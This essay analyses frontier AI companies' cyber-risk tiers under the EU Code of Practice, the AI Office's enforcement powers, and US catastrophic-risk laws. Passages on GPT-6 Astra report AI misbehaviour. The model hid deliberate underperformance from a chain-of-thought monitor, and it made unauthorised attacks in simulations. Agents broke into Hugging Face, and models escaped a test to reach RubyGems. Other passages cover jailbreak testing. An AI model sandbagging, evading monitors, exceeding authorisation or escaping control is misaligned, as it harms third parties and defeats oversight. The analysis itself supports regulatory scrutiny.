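The Framework as a whole must be state of the art, not merely best practice. The glossary bases best practice on the methods that providers accept as best, so a company with far higher tiers than its competitors would struggle to defend them. This protects less if all the companies raise their tiers together. But the state of the art also includes research, and METR says it doesn't believe its own example is state of the art, so a company with a laxer tier than METR's would need to explain why.

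The duty to justify the tiers is probably the most important limit. A company must show how using them ensures that the risk is acceptable. The justification has to refer to the harm the model might cause, because if "acceptable" only meant "below our tiers", any tier would satisfy the duty. The company must also take its own risk analysis into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so it can't ignore a "critical" rating for cyber risk because the model is below its tier. If the company raises a tier, it must record how and why in the Framework's changelog.

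The European Commission has published one detailed interpretation of an open-ended part of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers Commitment 8 on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the text's wording, context and purpose, along with the EU principle of effet utile, which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. Under Measure 4.1, the same approach would count against a risk tier that no model is likely to reach for years.

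These limits should rule out absurd tiers, but they don't settle reasonable disagreements. One company might require strong safeguards at eight hours and another only at 40, and both could reasonably defend their choice. At the UK rate of progress, the second company would introduce its safeguards about 11 months later. The choice between the two thresholds depends largely on how much harm is tolerable in the meantime, and the Code gives no figure for that.

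A capability figure in the Code would soon have become outdated, since models passed METR's eight-hour tier within about nine months. A harm figure would stay useful for longer, because a cyber-attack that costs €1 billion is just as damaging after a better model comes out.

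## The cyber tiers companies have written

Several companies wrote cyber tiers in voluntary safety policies before the Code existed, and much of the public wording still comes from those policies. Some companies have since written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of its Framework under the Code and the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law, with tiers for cyber offence and other risks.

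The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading developers, compared its members' wording in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published on 13 February 2026. The comparison covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta has published its tiers even though it refused to sign the Code. xAI and Mistral have both signed the Safety and Security Chapter, but the comparison leaves them out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI's Risk Management Framework among twelve published policies, but nothing from Mistral. That doesn't put Mistral in breach, because the Code requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Framework only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

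### Six companies' wording

Many of the tiers mention zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, and hardened targets, which are systems their owners have made unusually difficult to break into. This table shortens the Forum's wording and gives only the highest tier for Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Company | What the model can do at this tier | Whose capability it describes | Yardstick in the wording |
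|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give material help in finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled attacker, for instance with undergraduate-level knowledge | Comparison with other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Any attacker, or the model alone | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Any attacker | Expected harm, without a figure |
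| Meta | Take over a well-protected corporate network; find and exploit critical zero-days in popular software; enable mass fraud | The model alone for network takeovers and zero-days; fraudsters for mass fraud | Targets that follow best practice; exploitation before defenders can fix the flaw; "widespread economic damage" |
| Microsoft | Give meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or in devising new strategies against hardened targets | A low-skilled attacker for vulnerabilities; a well-resourced expert for new strategies | None |
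| OpenAI | Develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model alone | None |

None of the six companies' tiers includes a test score. The companies keep their tests separate, so somebody has to decide whether a score meets a tier that uses words such as "material" and "hardened". METR's example tier, by contrast, starts when a model solves eight-hour hacking challenges half the time, so anyone with the challenges could check whether a model has reached it.

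The Frontier Model Forum explains why companies nevertheless prefer capability thresholds. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. Risk thresholds address the harm directly, but companies find them hard to apply because risk estimates are so uncertain. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. The Forum also sees merit in using compute to decide which models need attention, then comparing each of those with a reference model. The EU rules already work partly this way, with the Act's 10^25 compute threshold and the Code's safe reference models.

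### Where the tiers converge

The Forum found that companies' cyber thresholds commonly cover models that significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can run an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step, because a model that can find them no longer depends on flaws others have found.

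The companies' tiers agree less about non-experts than they appear to. Only Microsoft specifically mentions low-skilled attackers. Amazon assumes an attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, Anthropic's wording covers attackers of any skill, and OpenAI's middle tier refers to "small organizations". A model that coached beginners through ordinary attacks could therefore stay below OpenAI's two upper tiers. METR acknowledged the same gap in its example.

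Even OpenAI's lowest tier, Tier 1, includes models that give material technical assistance to live operations using known methods. One of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. The 20,000 unconnected petty criminals in the earlier invented example, who each hacked one small firm, could all have been using a Tier 1 model, provided that it helped them with familiar techniques and didn't automate the attacks. The Forum also leaves open how to treat help that causes damage cumulatively, through many novices.

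According to the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' frameworks also generally don't discuss thresholds for well-resourced groups, such as state hacking teams, even though these groups may be able to cause the greatest harm. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from the tools at first and may care more about international norms. That is a weak reason to leave them out, since the Code's reference to greater potential impact covers experienced attackers too. Microsoft's highest tier, which involves a well-resourced expert, comes closest to covering them.

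### Who decides what is significant

The Forum admits that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" have no agreed definition. It says developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable, and warns that this subjectivity makes safety benchmarks harder to compare across companies. It would like the industry to agree on what counts as significant uplift, but doesn't propose a number.

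Suppose two companies run the same trial and find that 4% of novices complete an attack without the model and 12% with it. One company could accurately say that the model triples the success rate and put it in a higher tier. The other could say, just as accurately, that the model adds only eight percentage points and that 88% of novices still fail.

Amazon measures uplift against other publicly available research and tools, which improve every year, so a model can give attackers more help than its predecessor without coming closer to the tier. OpenAI avoids this problem in its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, which compares the model with tools available in 2021, but its cyber tiers don't set a baseline year.

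Companies also don't agree on what "hardened" means. Some refer to patched systems and others to best practice, and the Forum notes that they have reached little consensus on which security practices are best. A corporate network with every update installed may still have a careless administrator, so if a model broke into it, two testers could disagree about whether the network was hardened.

### Deaths and dollars

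OpenAI does use harm figures in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework treats a risk as systemic if it is a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which also counts serious injuries. The word "including" leaves room for other severe harms, and OpenAI then describes cyber offence in almost the same words as the Code.

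OpenAI warns that its older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, may define catastrophic risk differently. The *Preparedness Framework* treats severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, while the damage figure in the document for regulators is $1 billion. Yet the highest cyber tier is nearly identical in the two documents, so OpenAI evidently didn't derive it from the harm figures. If it had, the tier would normally be lower in the document for regulators, because a less capable model could cause the smaller loss.

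OpenAI may still use the figures in work around the tier, such as choosing which attacks to study or deciding whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It says it considers the scale and probability of harm, and that it estimates both for cyber offence. But a reader can't tell from the tiers how a 50-death threshold would change any model's rating.

The other companies' cyber tiers describe harm only in words. Microsoft refers to "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, and Meta to widespread economic damage. A figure matters most for Google DeepMind's tier, because it depends on expected harm. In the invented hospital example, the model added €100 million a year to expected damage. The model has reached Google's tier only if that amounts to "severe scale", and the wording is too vague to tell. Anthropic's compliance framework covers catastrophic risk as California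 defines it, so the Californian figures presumably apply there too.

### OpenAI rates Astra Critical

OpenAI has two names for much the same levels of cyber capability, one in each document:

| Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework | Safeguards required by the Preparedness Framework | First model at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2: substantial help to small organisations by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | High | Enough to minimise the risk sufficiently before deployment | One released in February 2026 |
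| Tier 3: zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attacks from a general goal | Critical | The same, and also during development | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, cites strong preliminary results but gives no scores. The company applied a safety margin by tightening its controls before it had shown that Astra met the threshold.

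OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Much of the evidence concerned V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known V8 flaws into working attacks, though it probably relied partly on memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from a later year and used that to take control. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two zero-days.

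The most persuasive evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

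Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successful attacks included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. In a separate test, Astra completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. On tasks that involved avoiding detection, it succeeded only 52% of the time.

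OpenAI's threshold requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular found flaws in more products, but not in any that it considered fully hardened. OpenAI's decision is reasonable if "hardened" means well protected by ordinary commercial standards. A company that took it to mean the best available protection could have kept the model at High, citing Irregular's results and arguing that two products aren't "many".

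The cyber tests also have no published pass mark. For biology, the system card gives indicative thresholds, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, and reports that Astra exceeded those for the High level in three tests out of four. For cyber capability, it gives only the scores and the conclusion. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI sets performance levels in advance but makes the final decision by "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That judgement led to a cautious conclusion for Astra, but the tier's wording does not guarantee the same caution next time.

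OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, caught less than 11% of the cases. The same monitor had caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. This hardly affects the rating of a model already in the highest tier, but the company would have less reason to trust the score of a future model that falls just below a tier.

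### What OpenAI held back

The rating first affected OpenAI's own work. The company paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, partly because of the July attack in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

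OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from 3 September, calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

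In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue access, which allows such requests because defenders need these exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous, it completed 92%. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a set of arbitrary advanced requests. Most of the dangerous capability is therefore still in the model, and whether the risk is acceptable depends on whether the safeguards hold.

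OpenAI tested its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in one set, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest got past the model's own training, though an attacker would also have to get past separate filters. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place.

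The evidence on whether Astra attacks on its own initiative is less consistent. In an OpenAI simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in the UK institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests put the model in different situations, and OpenAI's result may not extend to the institute's. A signatory that relied only on OpenAI's test would have underestimated this risk.

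On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. This is consistent with its tiers, which don't depend on how much a model costs to run.

### Anthropic sorts requests as well as models

Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with a substantially different one on 24 February 2026, 11 days after the Forum's report, so the Forum's comparison uses wording from an earlier version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions linked capability levels to required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect from 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and its notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix. A reader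 looking for Anthropic's cyber tiers now has to start with the compliance framework it wrote for California.

Even a very capable model is hard to place under the older wording. Claude Mythos Preview completed both of the UK institute's simulated attack networks, which looks like the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". But one of Anthropic's examples is extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect, and the simulated corporate network had no defenders. Anthropic could use the same result to argue that the model fits the wording or that it doesn't. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, raises the same problem because the wording contains no score to compare with the model's results.

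Anthropic has said more about what users may do with Claude Fable 5, which shares a system card with Claude Mythos 5. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company re-deployed Fable 5 worldwide and sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The two middle groups cover higher-risk and lower-risk dual-use work, which could help attackers or defenders, such as looking for flaws in a program. The safeguards allow, monitor or block a request depending on its group. Automated classifiers detect dangerous uses, while many defensive and general IT tasks remain available.

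Anthropic and OpenAI both released a strong model to the public and restricted the most dangerous uses. OpenAI also published a cyber rating for its model and the test results behind it. Anthropic's four groups classify requests rather than the model, so they don't replace a tier. Under the Code, a company needs a tier to decide how strong its safeguards must be, and classifying requests is one of those safeguards. If a model became twice as good at finding flaws, the same request would stay in the same group, although a misclassification would do more damage.

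The companies have made more progress towards a common scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that there is no agreed way to describe the difference. It published a draft severity scale so that developers and governments can discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system. Such a scale would help the AI Office compare how well safeguards work, but it wouldn't show whether two companies start requiring them at the same capability level.

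### Do the tiers meet the Code's requirements?

Measure 4.1 requires tiers to describe capabilities, be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI clearly meet the condition on capabilities. Google DeepMind probably does, because its tier concerns the help a model gives to attackers, and the Code allows a company to add an estimate of harm. The Code does not require Meta to submit tiers to the AI Office, but Meta's tier for mass fraud might not meet the condition, because it describes the damage more than the capability that causes it.

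Measurability is the weakest point, and on the public wording alone, none of the six companies fully meets this requirement. A company could make Amazon's tier measurable by recruiting 60 people with undergraduate training in security, giving half of them the model and counting how many in each group find and exploit a new vulnerability. It would also have to decide in advance how large a difference counts as "material". The published tiers don't include that step. OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds measurable and has many test results, but it hasn't published the scores at which a model moves from one tier to the next.

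OpenAI has a clearer problem with the requirement for an unreached tier. Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in its public Frontier Governance Framework, has almost the same description as the Critical threshold that Astra meets. If Astra has reached Tier 3, the framework has no unreached cyber tier. Companies with a single cyber tier will have the same problem once one of their models reaches it.

None of this proves a breach, because OpenAI describes its public document as a summary, and the AI Office may hold a fuller version with pass marks and a fourth tier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The September decision on Astra still used the existing Critical threshold, so a new tier would have to come from that revision or from the unpublished Framework.

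OpenAI already has much of what it needs to write a fourth tier. In Irregular's tests, Astra couldn't break into a fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. The tier could begin when a model solves four of those seven without help, or succeeds against a target that Irregular classes as fully hardened. It would describe a capability that an outside laboratory could measure.

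## How the AI Office checks tiers that companies set themselves

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's unpublished Framework contains a fourth cyber tier, or whether Amazon has decided how much help to attackers counts as "material". The AI Office can find out, because signatories must send it documents that they don't have to publish. If those documents aren't good enough, the Office can use its powers under the AI Act to ask for more, test the model itself and, ultimately, take it off the EU market.

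### What companies send and what they publish

A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework, and every update to it, within five business days of approval. Since approval is due at least two weeks before a release, the Office should have the tiers about a week before the model comes out.

The Code requires a company to submit a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report must contain all the test results that matter for understanding the risk, an account of how testers ran and scored each test, and a detailed justification for accepting the risk. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. If no outsider tested the model, the company must explain why. The Code doesn't make the company wait for the Office's approval, so most of the checking happens once the model is in use.

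A company may send the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for accepting the risk and details of the safety margin, but it need not include the test results. The Office may therefore have the company's reasons for a cyber rating up to three weeks before it has the test results that support them.

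The company must update the Model Report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, and must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The Code's examples include a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model", so other companies with comparable models may have had to review their own reports after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

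The public sees much less. Even where the Code requires a public summary of a Framework or Model Report, the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A summary could give a model's cyber rating and describe the test results in general terms, without including any scores.

A company writes a Model Report before it puts a model on the market, so the Office may also have no report on a model that the company uses only internally. It would have to ask about such a model. Signatories must keep records for this purpose, including their key decisions on risk and their reasons for choosing particular methods.

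### The powers, from questions to fines

The European Commission calls informal technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough.

Article 91 allows the AI Office to request documents and information. According to Mondaq, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For a cyber tier, the Office could ask for the test protocol, the pass mark and the records of the meeting where they were approved.

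Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. The Office could then repeat a company's own cyber test and see whether it gets the same result.

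The scientific panel can also trigger an evaluation by issuing a "qualified alert" about systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts to the panel, including Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Safety and Security Chapter. The panel could warn, for instance, that a model rated below a company's top cyber tier can do what that tier describes. The alert would not prove that the tier is flawed, but it would allow the Office to test the model without first going through a round of questions.

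Under Article 93, the Office can require a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must establish that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

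Lawyers disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to provide information or access. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq puts it at the full 3% or €15 million. Mondaq is probably right, because it traces the lower figures to Article 99(5), which covers providers of AI systems rather than models.

### Five ways to fault a cyber tier

| Fault | What the AI Office would have to show | Likely evidence |
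|---|---|---|
| Missing | The Framework has no cyber tier, or the model has already reached the highest one | The Framework and the company's own rating of the model |
| Not measurable | A competent tester couldn't tell from the company's documents whether a model has reached the tier | Test protocols and pass marks, or the lack of them |
| Unjustified | The company hasn't explained how the tier keeps the risk acceptable, or its own risk estimate contradicts the explanation | The Framework, the Model Report and answers to follow-up questions |
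| Below the state of the art | Better ways of setting tiers exist and the Framework falls short of them | Other companies' Frameworks, research and expert advice |
| Not followed | The model reached the tier without the required safeguards, or the company released it against its own criteria | Records of decisions, whistleblowers and the Office's own tests |

A missing tier is the easiest fault to prove. If OpenAI's full Framework has no tier above the one GPT-6 Astra reached, the company's own rating of the model as Critical is most of the evidence.

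Measurability is harder to check, because a company can answer that it has tests and that experts judge the results as a whole. The Office could give two qualified evaluators the same test results and the tier's wording. If they disagree about whether the model belongs in the tier, the company will struggle to call the tier measurable.

To prove that a tier is unjustified, the Office has to examine the company's reasoning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may contain such a tier. Its public wording requires cyber safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company could have followed its cyber tiers exactly and still lacked the safeguards that would have prevented the attack. The Office could reasonably ask why those tiers required so little for a model rated High while it was still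 in testing.

The Office is well placed to judge the state of the art because it holds every signatory's unredacted Framework. But the Frameworks are confidential, so even if the Office knows that four companies require strong safeguards at a lower level of capability than a fifth does, it may find it difficult to cite their Frameworks in a case against the fifth. Recital (a) also allows a company to use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk, though few companies could claim this about a leading model's cyber abilities.

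The Office has its strongest case against a company that breaks its own rules, because it needn't decide how much harm is tolerable. Signatories must assess their adherence to their Frameworks at least every 12 months after a release and list any departures. The Code doesn't require them to send that assessment to the Office automatically, so the Office would have to request it. It could also learn of a breach through the complaint and whistleblower tools that Mätzler says it has launched.

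None of these faults is automatically a breach of the law, because the Code is voluntary and the Commission imposes fines for breaches of the Act. The Commission would have to show that, because of the faulty tier, the company had failed in its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That would be fairly easy to show if the company had no cyber tier and nothing in its place, but much harder if its tier were only less strict than a competitor's.

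### The talks over Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber

Before August 2026 the Office could not compel developers to give it access to a model, so it relied on their cooperation. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview but had not yet discussed access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wouldn't say whether it had asked for access. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body that had tested Mythos directly.

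Agence Europe reports that Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. That may help the AI Office, which ENISA supports, but ENISA could study the model to prepare Europe's defences without checking whether Anthropic put it in the right tier.

In May, the Commission had not decided which of its departments would use GPT-5.5 Cyber, and Regnier gave no details of how they would keep such access secure. This is a serious problem for cyber tests in particular, because evaluators need a version of the model with few safeguards to check a tier properly, and that is the version an attacker would most like to steal.

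Since 2 August, the AI Office can require companies to give it access. Virkkunen had told members of the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary".

### The first requests

The Office sent its first requests under Article 91 within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety and covered the security of models, testing by independent outsiders, and monitoring after release. The other concerned copyright and training data summaries, and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published those summaries or taken part in informal talks. The often-quoted figure of 30 companies is therefore little guide to how widely the Office is checking cyber risk.

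According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission didn't write to every advanced developer because it was already in close contact with some. The three published safety topics don't include the tiers themselves. The closest topic is outside testing, because a company's answers could show whether an independent evaluator agreed with its cyber rating.

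The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, requests to model providers are binding, and ignoring one can lead to a fine. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic wasn't public.

On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies for information. She told dpa (2026), the German news agency, that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. The Code is more lenient and allows a model that has reached a high cyber tier onto the market if safeguards make the risk acceptable and the company has defined a further tier above it. OpenAI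 had released Astra, with its Critical rating, five weeks before the interview.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) cites this report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* and notes that The Next Web, which published her article, had not independently verified the claim.

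The further questions of 6 November covered how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Brussels had admitted that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

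To check a company's tiers, the AI Office relies mainly on what the company tells it. If a company doesn't know that its agents have broken into another firm's systems, its Model Report will understate the cyber risk even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it had apparently not yet used Article 92 to test either company's models over the incidents. No finding on any company's cyber tier had become public.

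### Whether the rules reach models in testing

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to them. However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

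The Commission hasn't been entirely consistent about when the duties apply. It told Soares they apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

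On the official's reading, the Office could do little about a badly set cyber tier until the model was released or escaped. The wider reading fits the Code better, since signatories have agreed to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they continue developing a model. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could reconcile the two readings by treating an escape as evidence that the company assessed its risks badly during internal research. If it does, it will probably have to examine what each company's tiers required before release.

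### Access, staff and the missing figure

Critics doubt that the Office can do this work. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting expected the chapter to bind 5 to 15 providers, which would leave three to eight people for each. Those people also have to cover weapons, manipulation and loss of control, as well as cyber offence. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models.

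Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but wants the European Commission to give the Office more political backing, resources and expertise. The Office has a lead scientific adviser for testing models, and the Commission has sought outside contractors for technical work on AI safety, including the evaluation of agents. This should help with running tests, but the Office's staff still have to decide whether a company's reasoning is sound.

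The slow start is weaker evidence against the AI Office. Christoph compares it with early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect but fined nobody in the first year. If the AI Office opened proceedings in December or January, four or five months after gaining its powers, its pace would be similar.

More staff wouldn't make up for the lack of a harm figure. Suppose one company's cyber tier allows a model to add €50 million a year to expected damage, another's allows €500 million, and both companies explain their tiers clearly and follow them. Neither the Code nor the Act contains a figure that the Office could use to show that €500 million is too much.

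Defenders of the Code can reply that the company has to explain its tier. The Office can ask why a company set a tier where it did without first proving how much damage the model would cause, and a company that can't answer has failed to justify its tier. This is a good reply to the complaint that the Office has nothing to check against. It would work especially well if the Office asked every signatory how much added harm from cyber-attacks would make it withhold a model. The Office could then compare their answers, and a company whose tolerance was far from the others' would have to defend it.

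The reply is less convincing for penalties, because the Commission has to establish a breach before it can impose a fine. The duty to justify a tier is therefore most useful against companies that explain themselves badly. A company with a complete and carefully argued explanation could say that it has done what Article 55 requires and that the Commission merely prefers a lower tolerance.

The Office could narrow the range of acceptable answers through guidance, which signatories have agreed to follow when they interpret the Code. Its limit on marginal-risk clauses worked in a similar way, restricting one argument for accepting more risk without setting a number. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* places that limit at the Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026. The Office doesn't appear to have published guidance since then on how severe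 a cyber-attack must be, and no later Taskforce meeting seems to have dealt with the question in public. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October, but the European Commission lists its subjects as loss of control, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems.

Binding commitments under Article 93 may be a quicker way to get a figure. In a structured dialogue, OpenAI could offer to start its next cyber tier at a set score on a hacking test, or to withhold any model it expects to add more than a stated amount of damage. Once the Commission made the offer binding, the Office could check later models against it. The figure would apply only to OpenAI, but it would be the first in the EU scheme that a developer couldn't change by rewriting its own Framework.

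## The casualty and damage figures in US state laws

AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. But each developer decides which model capabilities create such a risk, and none of the laws currently forbids releasing a model that poses one.

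### Which developers the laws cover

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a model will "materially contribute" to harm of that size.

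Deaths and serious injuries count together, and the total must be more than 50. An incident that killed 3 people and seriously injured 48 would meet the threshold. An attack that hurts nobody can still qualify if it meets the damage figure instead.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a model above the threshold and $40 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but not a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments.

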